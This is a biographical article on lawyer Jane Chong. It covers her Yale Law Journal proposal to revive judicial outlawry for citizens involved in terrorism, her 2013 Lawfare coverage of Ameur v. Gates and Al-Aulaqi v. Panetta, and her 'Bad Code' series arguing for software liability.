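# Jane Chong: legal training, Lawfare writing and later legal career

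## Legal education and the Yale article on targeted killing

Jane Chong is an American lawyer and a former deputy managing editor of Lawfare, an online publication on national security law that Benjamin Wittes, Robert Chesney and Jack Goldsmith founded in 2010. Her best-known work is "Bad Code", a five-part series that ran in October 2013 in Security States, Lawfare's feed at *The New Republic*. In it she argued that software makers should bear some legal liability for insecure products. Ten months earlier, while still a law student, she published a long article on how the US government could lawfully kill one of its citizens without a trial.

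Chong's *Targeting the Twenty-First-Century Outlaw* appeared in the December 2012 issue of the *Yale Law Journal* as a Note, the term American law reviews use for a long research article by a law student. Chong credits a seminar with the Yale professor Owen Fiss for the idea. The author note lists a B.A. from Duke University in 2009 and a J.D. from Yale Law School in 2014, which she had not yet received. Lawfare's biography page, *Jane Chong*, lists the same two schools without dates.

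### The Awlaki case

Targeted killing is a government's planned killing, without trial, of a particular person outside its custody. On September 30, 2011, American drones fired Hellfire missiles at a convoy in Yemen and killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a cleric born in New Mexico who held US and Yemeni citizenship. US officials never prosecuted him, but they said he had taken on an operational role in al Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula and had instructed the man accused of trying to blow up a Detroit-bound airliner on Christmas Day 2009.

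His father, Nasser al-Aulaqi (the spelling in the court papers), had tried to stop the killing a year before it happened. On August 30, 2010, he sued the President, the Secretary of Defense and the director of the CIA. He asked the court to forbid them to kill his son unless the son posed a "concrete, specific, and imminent threat" that nothing short of lethal force could reasonably meet, and to make the government disclose how it chose citizens as targets. Government lawyers would neither confirm nor deny that the government had authorized anything. On December 7, 2010, Judge Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case, *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, without ruling on the merits.

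Robert Chesney summarized the 83-page opinion in Georgetown Law's *al-Aulaqi v. Obama (D.D.C. Dec. 7, 2010) (dismissing suit)*. Bates held that the father lacked standing, the legal right to bring the constitutional claims, because nothing prevented his son from presenting himself peacefully at the US embassy in Yemen and the son had shown no sign of wanting an American court to protect him. Bates also found that the case raised political questions, which judges leave to the elected branches. He would have had to decide how closely Awlaki worked with al Qaeda, how imminent a threat he posed and what else might stop him.

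Within two days, *The Hole in the Heart of Judge Bates' Al-Aulaqi Decision* (2010), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objected that a President could now escape review of such a killing simply by keeping quiet about it. Chong shares this worry about secrecy, but she also built on Bates's statement that no citizen may use the American courts while evading American law enforcement. She reasoned that if access to legal rights depends on a willingness to submit to the law, a court could identify a legitimate target by his refusal to submit, without having to measure how dangerous he was.

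### Due process and the rival proposals

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's life without due process of law. In a speech on March 5, 2012, Attorney General Eric Holder said that this does not require the President to get a judge's approval before using force abroad against a senior operational leader of a terrorist group, even a US citizen, and he alluded to Bates's ruling as support. Chong responds that Bates dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction and decided nothing about due process. The Supreme Court requires at least notice and an opportunity for a hearing. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), which concerned the detention of a citizen as an enemy combatant, a plurality of the justices said that all three branches have a role when individual liberties are at stake. Chong thinks the case for involving judges is even stronger when the government means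 to kill. She also thinks Holder's assurance that the President would keep Congress informed does not satisfy due process, because the founding generation used the term to mean proceedings in court.

She also makes the practical argument that officials have a reason to prefer killing as the simpler choice, since judges review detentions but not killings. A court can, at least in principle, correct a mistaken detention. In 2004 the CIA held Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, in Afghanistan for months before conceding that it had the wrong man.

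Other scholars had already proposed ways to bring judges in. Richard Murphy and Afsheen Radsan suggested in 2009 that targets could sue officials for damages after an attack. They conceded that the courts' role would be "vanishingly small", and Chong thinks Bates's reasoning shrinks it to nothing: the plaintiff must either have survived the missile or have a relative whom the court will hear. (Families of the dead had in fact filed such a suit in July 2012, and Chong covered a hearing in it for Lawfare the next year.)

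A full trial in the suspect's absence would give him far more protection, but prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt using intelligence they could not show in public. If the evidence were heard in secret, the trial would resemble the third proposal, a special targeted killing court. Its supporters modeled it on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears only the government's side on wiretap requests and approved all 1,506 electronic surveillance requests in 2010.

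Chong calls a secret killing court the worst of both worlds. The target can't contest the case because he never learns of it, and the judge must decide, on the government's evidence alone, whether the target is threatening enough to kill. She regards that decision as the executive's job and would have courts review procedure instead.

### Outlawry in England and America

She wants to revive outlawry, an old common-law judgment that withdrew the law's protection from a fugitive who refused to answer a charge. Before the Norman Conquest, anyone could kill an outlaw with impunity, on the theory that a lawbreaker had gone to war with the community. Outlawry later became mainly a way to force people into court in civil suits, but it remained a punishment for treason and felony. In those cases, courts treated flight as a confession, and the outlaw faced execution without trial.

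Chong focuses on the safeguards that developed around outlawry. King John used outlawry against his enemies, and in 1215 Magna Carta allowed it only by the judgment of a person's peers or by the "law of the land", the phrase from which American due process descends. Under thirteenth-century procedure, a court first ordered the sheriff to arrest the accused. If the sheriff could not find the accused, he had to call for him at five successive county courts before the accused could be outlawed. By the fourteenth century private citizens had lost the right to kill an outlaw on sight, although Charles and Miller (2024) point out in *The New Outlawry* that summary killings still occurred. Judges also reversed outlawries for small errors, and a sixteenth-century statute gave some people outlawed for treason a year to surrender and reclaim their right to trial.

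American colonists imported the practice. Between 1782 and 1784, Pennsylvania's supreme court began outlawry proceedings against seventeen members and associates of the Doan family for crimes connected with aiding the British. After Aaron Doan was captured, the court sentenced him to death without a jury trial. John Dickinson, head of the state's executive council, doubted that this was legal and refused to carry out the warrant. The judges replied that Doan had denied himself a jury by refusing to submit. Chong takes this as proof that a court can rule on outlaw status independently of the executive, though she admits that the roles were the reverse of today's, since Pennsylvania's executive was trying to stop an execution. Dickinson's successor, Benjamin Franklin, pardoned Doan.

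North Carolina was the last state to declare fugitives outlaws whom citizens could kill. Under the state's 1866 statute, according to the online encyclopedia NCpedia, anyone could file an affidavit that a felony suspect had fled. A judge alone decided whether it was valid, and citizens could then legally kill the suspect if he ran after an order to surrender. Judges used the law in 1975 against Morrey Joe Campbell, whom prosecutors had charged with murder and assault, and against Arthur Parrish over a grocery store murder.

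In October 1976 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, in *Autry v. Mitchell* (1976), struck the statute down. Chong lists four defects that the judges found:

- no neutral judicial officer had to find probable cause;
- prosecutors needed neither an arrest warrant nor an indictment;
- nobody had to attempt to serve the papers and report that the suspect was missing;
- the suspect got no notice and no chance to be heard.

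She argues that a legislature could have repaired all four, so the ruling was not fatal to outlawry itself. Charles and Miller report that the court also found a violation of equal protection, and said that if the statute were a penal one it would have little difficulty calling the penalty cruel and unusual. The statute let armed civilians shoot accused felons of every kind, which Chong's version would not allow. Still, *Autry* is a more difficult precedent for her proposal than her list of repairs suggests. Charles and Miller, who cite her repeatedly for the history rather than for the proposal, also give far more weight to race. Chong acknowledges in a footnote that North Carolina's law had a racially fraught past, while they trace how colonial slave codes placed Black people outside the law's protection and exposed them to violence from any citizen they met.

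The Civil War also poses a problem for Chong's argument. In 1862 the Union general Henry Halleck declared that guerrillas forfeited their lives as outlaws, and Union troops executed captives without trial. Halleck then commissioned the scholar Francis Lieber to write a code for the army. The code, an ancestor of the Geneva Conventions, forbids declaring an enemy an outlaw whom any captor may kill without trial. Chong reads the ban as a response to battlefield executions that does not apply to outlawry by a court. But the same article of the code adds that the modern law of peace does not allow such outlawry either, which makes her reading hard to accept without more evidence.

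### The proposal, applied to one suspect

Chong sets four conditions: authorization by Congress, formal charges, notice, and reversal of the judgment if the person surrenders. In a hypothetical case, officials believe that an American hiding in a mountain district abroad organized a bombing that killed civilians, and that no one can reach him to arrest him.

Congress must already have passed an outlawry statute. It would cover only clearly defined capital crimes, ideally serious acts of terrorism against the United States, and could assign the cases to a special court or to the existing courts in Washington. Prosecutors then charge the man. They show a judge, in a closed session, that the evidence makes his guilt more likely than not. (Chong equates this with what a grand jury requires for an indictment. Grand juries actually need only probable cause, a lower bar.)

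The government would next publish the citizen's name in a central database, count on the world's media to spread it, and give him a deadline. In his *Hamdi* dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas had dismissed the idea of warning terrorists before bombing them. Chong agrees that notice of each planned strike would be self-defeating, but she demands notice when a citizen is about to go on the list and again once he is on it. This notice would also warn the people around him.

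If he surrenders before the deadline, he gets an ordinary criminal trial. If he doesn't respond, the court checks that the government has completed each step and declares him an outlaw. He then has a short time to appeal and a grace period to come in unharmed. After that, government agents may kill him, but never on American soil. Surrendering still restores his right to a trial, because his refusal was the only ground for using force. Chong wants the government to publish workable ways to surrender. Awlaki was presumed to be hiding hundreds of miles from the embassy in Sana'a, so she suggests that a man in his position could send word ahead and that the embassy could prepare to receive him.

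When officials have the wrong man, the scheme saves him if he hears the news and dares to come forward. He may not dare if he expects indefinite detention, and Chong concedes that ending such detention would make surrender a more realistic option. If he stays in hiding, his main protection is the closed hearing on the charges, where the judge sees only the government's evidence. That hearing is uncomfortably close to the killing court she rejects, although her judge considers a past crime instead of a future threat, and the suspect can answer later, which a secret court would never let him do. But her scheme still relies on judges to weigh evidence, and an innocent man who doesn't come in depends on how well they do it.

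### Constitutional objections

Her reply on attainder is the strongest. The Constitution bars bills of attainder, laws by which a legislature punishes named people without a trial. An outlawry statute names nobody and leaves each judgment to a court, so Congress would not be taking over the judges' role. A separate clause on treason limits forfeiture and forbids "corruption of blood", which punished a convict's innocent relatives. Chong reads it as restricting those effects while leaving Congress free to choose the traitor's own punishment.

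On cruel and unusual punishment, Chong follows *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), in which the Supreme Court looked to history in upholding the death penalty for murder. Outlawry was in use around the time of the founding. Alexander Hamilton called for an outlawry law in 1794, and a bill to regulate the procedure reached the House of Representatives in 1796. She argues that limiting outlawry to terrorists responsible for deaths would keep the punishment proportionate, and that letting only government agents carry it out would stop it from inviting mob violence as it once did. She also cites federal decisions from the 1970s that let police use deadly force on fleeing felons. Those decisions are weaker support than they appear, because the Supreme Court held in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) that the Fourth Amendment forbids shooting a fleeing suspect who poses no serious danger. The father's lawsuit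 had also invoked the Fourth Amendment, but Chong does not give the amendment its own section.

The proposal is most vulnerable on due process. Chong argues that the Constitution guarantees the choice of a trial, and notes that about 95 percent of felony convictions come from people who gave up that choice by pleading guilty. But an outlaw has only failed to appear, without expressly waiving trial as a defendant does in a guilty plea. To address this difference, she relies on cases in which defendants lost rights through their conduct. In *Illinois v. Allen* (1970), a disruptive defendant lost his right to stay in the courtroom, and in *Taylor v. United States* (1973), a man who fled partway through his trial could not complain that it continued without him.

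Both men had at least been present when their trials began. In *Crosby v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court refused to let a federal trial proceed when the defendant was absent from the start. Chong acknowledges that current doctrine is against her in ordinary cases but asks for more flexibility in terrorism cases, provided the government has met strict notice requirements. This is a lot to ask. It is hard to see how a defendant's absence could justify executing him without a trial if it cannot justify trying him in absentia.

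Later writers on targeted killing have taken different positions from Chong's. Paulsen (2015), who was not replying to her, holds that the war power applies to citizens who make war on the United States just as it does to foreigners, and that the President may strike wherever he judges appropriate. On that view, there is no legal gap for outlawry to fill. Vladeck (2014) defends judicial review and doubts that its availability should depend on the target's citizenship. Chong limited her scheme to citizens because their constitutional rights abroad were much better established, but she conceded that this limit would give terrorist groups another reason to recruit Americans. Six years after her article, D'Errico (2018) still weighed judicial review before a strike against review after it, and still described the executive as free to kill a citizen by drone without the formal process of a death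 sentence.

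## Reporting for Lawfare in 2013

Chong began writing for Lawfare in June 2013, six months after her Yale article came out. In the site's weekly roundup of June 29, *The Week That Was*, associate editor Raffaela Wakeman (2013) described her as "a Ford Foundation fellow spending some time with Lawfare" and pointed readers to her first post. Wakeman did not give the fellowship's terms or length. Chong was still a law student, so everything she wrote for the site in 2013 predates her J.D.

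Lawfare was a small operation, and its founders announced that same week that they had incorporated it as a separate nonprofit. On September 1, its third anniversary, Benjamin Wittes reminded readers that it had launched with no staff, three writers and nine visits. The next day, a link from the Huffington Post brought in more than 18,000 people in one morning. Much of the coverage that summer concerned Edward Snowden, the contractor who had leaked documents on the National Security Agency's surveillance programs.

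### The first post: Ameur v. Gates

Chong's first post, *EDVA Grants Motions to Dismiss in Ameur v. Gates* (2013), appeared on June 27. It reported that Gerald Bruce Lee, a federal judge in Virginia, had dismissed a former Guantánamo detainee's lawsuit a week earlier. The plaintiff, Mammar Ameur, was an Algerian captured in Pakistan in 2002. He spent three months in American custody at Bagram in Afghanistan and then more than five years at Guantánamo before going home in October 2008. In 2011 he sued 22 named officials and 100 unnamed ones for damages, alleging mistreatment and torture.

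Ameur had sued the officials personally, though Wakeman described the case in the roundup as a suit against the Defense Department. Six of Ameur's nine claims were based on international law and the Geneva Conventions, and the others on due process, the First Amendment's protection of religion and the Religious Freedom Restoration Act. He said that a military tribunal had wrongly labeled him an enemy combatant in 2004, and that the military cleared him for release in 2005 but did not tell his lawyer until 2007.

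Lee did not decide whether any of this was true, because the Military Commissions Act of 2006 bars courts from hearing such suits when the United States has determined that a foreign detainee was properly held as an enemy combatant. Lee also rejected the nonconstitutional claims on an alternative ground, that federal law made the United States the proper defendant and the government had not waived its immunity from suit.

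Chong's post is a short news report that sets out the facts, quotes the holding and links to the government documents on Ameur that *The New York Times* had published. She took no position on the ruling and did not discuss the main legal difficulty, on which Ameur's appeal depended: the Supreme Court had struck down a neighboring part of the same statute in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). Agee wrote for a unanimous Fourth Circuit panel in *Ameur v. Gates* (2014) that *Boumediene* protected only habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner asks a court whether his detention is lawful. Ameur was already free and wanted money, which the Constitution does not guarantee for every violation of a right. The 2005 clearance did not help him because the board that recommended his release had left the enemy combatant label in place. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2015 (*Ameur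 v. Gates*, 2015).

### The families' suit over the drone strikes

Three weeks after that post, Chong covered *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta*, a case much closer to her own research. It was a damages suit over the killing of three US citizens in Yemen: Anwar al-Awlaki, his sixteen-year-old son Abdulrahman, and Samir Khan, an alleged al Qaeda propagandist. Anwar's father, Nasser, whose attempt to prevent his son's killing had failed in court in 2010, sued on behalf of the estates of his son and grandson. Sarah Khan sued on behalf of her son Samir, who was riding in Awlaki's vehicle and died with him. Abdulrahman died two weeks later, when a drone fired at an open-air café in another part of the country. According to the complaint, the intended target of that strike was an Egyptian man, who reportedly survived.

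The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Constitutional Rights filed the suit on July 18, 2012. It named former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, former CIA director David Petraeus and two special operations commanders, William McRaven and Joseph Votel. As in Ameur's case, the plaintiffs wanted damages from the officials themselves. They alleged that the officials had violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. For Awlaki alone, they also claimed that the government's "kill list" amounted to a bill of attainder.

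*Oral Argument Preview* (Wakeman and Chong, 2013), published just before the hearing, explained the government's four grounds for dismissal. The main one was that the case raised political questions, an argument Judge Bates had accepted in 2010 in the father's earlier suit. (Wakeman and Chong misdated that suit to 2011.) The plaintiffs replied that judges routinely decide whether a threat was imminent and whether officials could have avoided lethal force.

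The government also argued that no law entitled the families to damages. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court had allowed people to sue federal officers personally for violating their constitutional rights, but it had refused since 1980 to extend that remedy to new situations. Government lawyers said courts should be especially reluctant to extend it in suits involving national security, military effectiveness, classified information and foreign affairs, and that this suit involved all four. The plaintiffs argued that dismissal would let officials unlawfully kill citizens without ever answering for it in court.

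The third ground was qualified immunity, which shields officials unless they violated a clearly established right. In May 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder had acknowledged the three deaths in a letter to Congress and described the constitutional standards the government applied in choosing targets. The plaintiffs thought the letter contradicted the claim that the officials could not have known whether constitutional protections applied. The government's last objection was that the parents had not completed the filings needed to represent the estates in Washington. The parents filed notice of their appointments two days before the hearing.

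### The hearing on July 19

Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard the argument on July 19, 2013. Wakeman and Chong (2013) reported that evening in *A Recap of Friday's Oral Arguments in Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta* that political questions had taken up most of the ninety minutes. Brian Hauck, who argued for the officials, relied on a decision in which the D.C. Circuit had refused to hear a suit over an American missile strike on a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant. Collyer pointed out that this case involved US citizens. She repeatedly asked what would limit the executive's power to kill a citizen abroad whom it considered dangerous, and Wakeman and Chong thought she seemed frustrated that Hauck would not propose a rule.

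Hauck said that officials had reviewed the decision extensively inside the executive branch. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Motion Hearing* (2013) records Collyer's reply: "The executive is not an effective check on the executive". Hauck then cited congressional oversight and noted that the relevant committees had known of the decision to target Awlaki before the strike. Still unsatisfied, Collyer asked where a citizen who had constitutional rights could assert them except in court. She asked again where the limit was, then answered herself: "And the limit is the courthouse door."

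Seven months after publishing much the same objections in her Yale article, Chong watched a federal judge put them to the government's lawyer.

Collyer also tried to find a case on which both sides could agree. She imagined a war with Switzerland in which Americans joined the Swiss army and died fighting the United States. She said they would surely have no constitutional claim. Instead of simply agreeing, Hauck cited a statement by President Obama that the government could not target citizens without due process. This led Collyer to ask where the due process had been in Awlaki's case. The plaintiffs' lawyers, Pardiss Kebriaei and Hina Shamsi, wouldn't concede the example either, and called it a far more difficult case than the one before the court.

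The plaintiffs argued that both strikes took place away from active hostilities and so fell outside the Authorization for Use of Military Force, the 2001 statute that let the President use force against al Qaeda and its allies. Collyer asked how anyone could draw that line when the enemy was an organization with members around the world. She also asked whether a judge could review a finding by senior officials that a threat was imminent, and what evidence the two sides would have to exchange if the case went forward. The plaintiffs' lawyers insisted that the court could manage the process but declined to outline a plan.

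Chong had designed her outlawry proposal to spare judges from assessing threats of this kind. Wakeman and Chong mentioned neither the proposal nor her article in the recap. They did not say who should win, but they wrote that the government "fumbled" by avoiding yes-or-no answers and that the plaintiffs also struggled to define the limits of their argument.

The transcript supports their account, although they changed a few words when quoting the judge. It reached the public much later than their account did. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta* shows that the court reporter filed the transcript on September 17 and that the restriction on its release lasted until mid-December. Until then, people had to visit the courthouse or buy a copy to read it.

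### The ruling in 2014

Collyer, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, dismissed the suit on April 4, 2014. Her opinion in *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta* (2014) rejected the government's main argument and held that the court could hear the case. The war powers of Congress and the President, she wrote, did not allow them to take a citizen's life without due process and without any judicial review. She acknowledged that this was inconsistent with Judge Bates's 2010 ruling. Another writer, Danzer (2014), reported the decision for Lawfare in *A Summary of Friday's Decision in al-Aulaqi v. Panetta*.

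She also found that the families had stated a plausible due process claim for Awlaki, whom the government had killed on purpose. For Samir Khan and Abdulrahman, the families had alleged only that officials should have taken more care to avoid harming bystanders, and negligence does not violate the Constitution. The attainder claim failed because Congress had passed no law against Awlaki. Chong had read the Bill of Attainder Clause the same way in defending outlawry.

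Her Fourth Amendment ruling is less convincing. She held that the government had not "seized" any of the three men, because drones are designed to kill, not capture. But Hauck had told her at the hearing that the strike on Awlaki was a seizure, and the Supreme Court had treated a fatal police shooting as a seizure in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985).

The suit finally failed on *Bivens*. Appeals courts had already refused damages to citizens who said the military had wrongly detained or abused them, and Collyer thought the same reasons applied to a killing. A trial would have required her to examine how officials chose targets, how the chain of command worked and what the strike meant for relations with Yemen. Awlaki's citizenship gave her "pause," but the D.C. Circuit had held that citizenship did not affect the analysis. She left Congress and the executive to decide whether such families should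 be able to claim damages.

In December 2013 Collyer had ordered the government to give her classified statements about the threat Awlaki posed, but it refused. She called its opposition "truculent" and said she would have let the suit continue if she had not been able to piece together enough facts from other records. These included the guilty plea of Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, the Christmas Day bomber, who said in court that he had conspired with Awlaki. She also took notice of a 2010 interview in which Awlaki declared that he would "never surrender". Chong would have made a refusal to surrender decisive, provided a court had first charged him and given him notice. Collyer relied instead on his role in al Qaeda and on the authorization from Congress.

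Chong had expected such suits to fail because courts might not hear the relatives. This one failed for a different reason. Collyer heard the relatives but found that the law gave them no remedy. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta* reports that the families decided not to appeal, and quotes Nasser al-Aulaqi as saying he had "lost faith in the American courts." He had not appealed in 2010 either, so no higher court resolved the disagreement between the two judges in his cases.

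### Daily news, an essay and the question of titles

Chong also helped with Lawfare's daily news digest, "Today's Headlines and Commentary". On August 21, 2013, she and Ritika Singh led it with the 35-year prison sentence of Chelsea Manning, then known as Bradley, the soldier who had given classified documents to WikiLeaks. On September 11, Chong (2013) marked the anniversary of the attacks with a more personal piece, *Shades of 9/11*, an essay on E.B. White's short 1948 portrait of the city, *Here Is New York*. White's book is famous for a passage imagining how a few planes could destroy New York, and the opening section of Chong's essay is headed "Prescience".

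Unlike any of this work, "Bad Code", which appeared in Security States in October, set out Chong's own legal position at length.

The only title given for Chong in a source from 2013 is Ford Foundation fellow. The biography that Lawfare now prints under her 2013 posts doesn't establish her position at the time. It was plainly written later, because it calls her a former deputy managing editor and lists a court clerkship. It mentions neither the Ford Foundation nor the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University. The Hoover title comes from *Code Red*, an article in favor of software liability in the Brown Political Review, a student magazine. The article calls her a "Hoover Institution law associate" while quoting her on why people don't worry about infected computers. It doesn't say when she held that position, and it describes the 2017 Equifax data breach as recent. She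 may well have held the title at some point, but there is no good basis for assigning it to 2013.

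## The "Bad Code" series on software liability

Chong's five-part series *Bad Code* ran in the Security States feed at *The New Republic*. She announced the parts on Lawfare on October 3, 11, 22, 30 and 31, 2013, and Lawfare put the series on one page on November 4. She argues that software makers know how to write safer programs but have little legal reason to do it consistently, and that Congress and the courts should give them one.

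### Users pay, and the comparison with cars

The harm Chong has in mind comes from vulnerabilities, defects that an attacker can use against the software or the systems that depend on it. In 2011 the US government warned operators of critical infrastructure about an attack on a vulnerability in software that utilities and factories used worldwide. The next year a researcher found almost two dozen vulnerabilities in programs that run power plants, airports and manufacturing sites. Chong describes an industry that releases software and fixes its defects later, while customers bear the losses.

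Her main precedent for changing this is car safety. In the 1960s, American courts hesitated to apply tort law to the design of cars. Tort law lets people sue over a wrongful injury even when they have no contract with whoever caused it. The usual claim is negligence, where the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, breached it and thereby caused damage. Over the next thirty years, courts came to require carmakers to take reasonable care to protect passengers in a collision. They also imposed strict liability, which needs no proof of carelessness, for defects that made a car unreasonably dangerous. Policy had concentrated on making people drive better until 1966, when Congress passed a law that gave a federal agency power to set safety rules.

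Chong wants a similar change of outlook for software, but she warns against simply copying the law on cars. A defective car usually endangers people or property. Software ranges from video games to aircraft navigation systems, and the damage from a flaw varies just as widely.

### Imperfect software, avoidable flaws

Chong agrees with opponents of liability that nobody can write perfect software. She cites an estimate from a Carnegie Mellon University consortium that commercial software contains 20 to 30 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and notes that Windows XP had at least 40 million lines. At that rate, 40 million lines would contain 800,000 to 1.2 million bugs, though this figure is extrapolated from an industry estimate. Only some of those bugs would be vulnerabilities, because many coding errors make a program slow or unreliable without helping an attacker.

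She also explains why software is hard to secure. The software security expert Gary McGraw blamed connectivity, extensibility and complexity: old programs were being connected to networks their designers had never planned for, plug-ins and updates kept changing software, and programs were growing too large for anyone to check completely. Chong adds a fourth cause, monoculture. Almost everyone runs the same operating system, so a single attack could work almost everywhere.

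Even so, software makers may not be doing all they can. In 40 million scans, the security company Qualys found that 10 percent of vulnerabilities accounted for 90 percent of exposures. One of the most common serious flaws was still the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, a flaw Chong calls entirely preventable. She also points to commercial aircraft, whose software must meet a demanding safety standard, DO-178C. Drones were exempt, and in 2010 a software fault made Navy operators briefly lose control of one, which flew into restricted airspace over Washington.

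The aviation example suggests that makers can work more carefully when the law requires it, but it doesn't show what the same care would cost for a word processor, and Chong gives no estimate. She relies instead on an idea from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who compared hurried code to a debt that gathers interest until someone rewrites it. The research firm Gartner projected in 2010 that this "technical debt" could reach $1 trillion worldwide by 2015. Chong objects that software makers build up this debt while users bear the burden.

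### Why users can't fix the market

If insecure code is so costly, one might expect customers to demand better. Jim Harper of the libertarian Cato Institute made this kind of argument about internet service providers in 2005, writing that shifting liability onto them would erode users' "focus on self-awareness and self-help" and suppress a growing market in security services. Chong thinks the free-market case against software liability works the same way.

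Chong replies with the story of Mary Mallon, the New York cook better known as Typhoid Mary. In the summer of 1906, six of the eleven people in a household where Mallon cooked caught typhoid. She carried the bacterium without feeling ill, and after three years in quarantine she went back to cooking under false names.

In Chong's comparison, software users are just as apathetic, because they often feel no symptoms. Experts estimated that criminals had taken over 10 percent of American computers for botnets, networks of infected machines that send spam or attack other targets, and the owners rarely noticed. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders a negative externality. Users also don't understand the risk. In a 2012 survey of some 350,000 people for Skype, 40 percent of adults said they did not update their software when prompted. Users also have little market power. Mallon tried working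 as a laundress, but it paid less than cooking. Software users can't easily switch either, since security defects tend to stay hidden until a program has become the standard.

The analogy works well for externalities, and it explains why better information alone wouldn't be enough. But Chong also reports that about 90 percent of successful exploits hit unpatched systems, which complicates her argument, because a software maker could answer that it had released a fix and the customer had ignored it. Any liability law would have to specify who pays in that case, and the series doesn't. Later writers haven't settled the question either. *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate*, a 2024 survey by DFRLab, a unit of the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, found that 40 of 123 texts raised the user's own conduct, with nine in favor of having the law take it into account and two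 against.

### What existing law offers users

A customer with a faulty product can normally sue for breach of contract. Software makers avoid this with licenses that disclaim almost all responsibility and that customers must accept before using the program. In the 1980s, some commentators expected judges to protect customers from unfair terms under the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of model laws that every state has adopted at least in part. Chong writes that since roughly the mid-1990s, courts have instead enforced the licenses, assuming that buyer and seller bargain as equals.

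Besides disclaimers, contract claims face the problem that much software is free. A contract claim requires consideration, meaning each side gave something of value. In 2012 hackers posted 6.5 million scrambled LinkedIn passwords, and users sued the company for failing to protect their data as promised. A federal court in California dismissed the case the following spring, partly because free and paying members had the same privacy policy. The plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that they paid for security in particular.

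Judges have also tended to treat a demand for reasonable security as a demand for perfect security. Chong uses two cases against General Motors to show why this is wrong. In *Evans* (1966), the plaintiff complained that a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon lacked the frame rails that protected passengers from side impacts in many other cars. The Seventh Circuit rejected the claim because a manufacturer had no duty to make a car "accident-proof or foolproof". Two years later, in *Larsen*, the Eighth Circuit considered the steering shaft of a Chevrolet Corvair. General Motors again said that it did not have to build a crash-proof car. The court thought this was irrelevant because the company could have designed a car that made crashes less harmful. Software makers could likewise reduce vulnerabilities without eliminating them. This is a better car comparison than the one in Part 1 because it doesn't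 depend on software being as dangerous as a car.

A negligence claim also requires causation, and courts tend to blame the hacker alone. In 2012 a federal court in California rejected a claim of unfair business practices against Sony over a data breach, because Sony had not profited from the theft. Chong objects that companies do profit from the careless development that makes such breaches possible.

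Chong considers the economic loss doctrine a much bigger obstacle. It generally limits tort claims to cases of bodily injury or damage to property other than the product itself, while victims of most security breaches lose money or data. In 2000 a Texas court held that the doctrine barred negligence claims by Hou-Tex, an oil and gas company that had accused a software firm of failing to disclose and fix a bug. The Supreme Court had defended the doctrine in *East River* (1986), reasoning that commercial parties can decide in their contract who bears a financial loss. Chong replies that ordinary software users lack that bargaining power.

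Twelve years later, *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) described much the same near-immunity, with some exceptions. Courts have let suits proceed when faulty code injured someone, as when a heart monitor burned a patient's heart. The economic loss doctrine also varies by state. In litigation over a data breach at the retailer Target, a federal court reviewed the doctrine in eleven states and found that in six it did not bar the claims at the outset.

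Chong's examples of LinkedIn and Sony raise another problem, because both companies lost data from their own systems and the plaintiffs didn't claim that either had sold them a vulnerable program. DFRLab treats the liability of companies that hold data separately from that of companies that sell software, and a law written for one group might do little about the other.

### Chong's proposal and two critics

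Daniel Geer, a computer security expert, thought users should remain responsible for their own safety online, which he called the worst choice "except for all the others". He warned that if software manufacturers were responsible, the country would soon need a digital Food and Drug Administration. Roger Grimes, another security specialist, argued that because all software has bugs, every vendor, even a one-person shop, would be liable for honest mistakes.

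Chong says both men picture liability as a big red button, when legislators could build a machine with many levers. This answers Grimes well, because a negligence rule does not punish mistakes that reasonable care would have missed. Geer's objection holds up better. Chong wants stricter standards for critical software and suggests independent audits and a public rating system for everyone else, all of which somebody would have to write and police. She closes by reminding readers that people already accept drug trials and food inspections, which comes close to granting Geer's prediction while denying that it is so terrible. Geer soon changed sides. Citing a news report from August 2014, Musser counts him among the security experts who have called for more liability.

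Under Chong's scheme, software makers' duties would depend on what the software is for. Makers of software for life-critical systems and critical infrastructure would pay for harm from products that fell short of set standards, or for flaws they failed to fix in time. Licenses could no longer disclaim all liability. Other makers would have modest duties, enforceable through private suits or government fines. Chong cites as a model of restraint a 2006 Indiana data-breach statute, which requires companies to notify the people affected but leaves enforcement to the state attorney general.

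Chong would exempt contributors to open-source projects from liability. They publish their source code, so users can inspect and change it, and she thinks this makes the users responsible. She adds that code is a language, and that badly drafted liability rules could burden free speech. Her first reason is hard to reconcile with Part 3, where she describes users as technically illiterate. DFRLab points to other reasons for an exemption: the threat of lawsuits could drive away unpaid volunteers, and a single package may have hundreds of contributors. Only nine of its 123 texts discussed the question, and none favored making open-source developers liable. Chong would not extend the exemption to free proprietary software. If users provide their data in exchange for the software, she writes, a harmful breach could still lead to fines or damages.

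### Judging the process or the product

Chong would have courts judge negligence by how a company develops its software. She says vulnerability counts may reflect a program's popularity more than its security. Companies that followed best practices, such as regular independent audits, could use that as a defense.

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, and Benjamin Zipursky have argued for products liability instead. According to the Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023), she considers it a better foundation than negligence because it gives makers stronger incentives and is better suited to complex legal issues. As Musser explains it, a court would examine the code itself and ask whether a reasonable alternative design could have prevented the harm.

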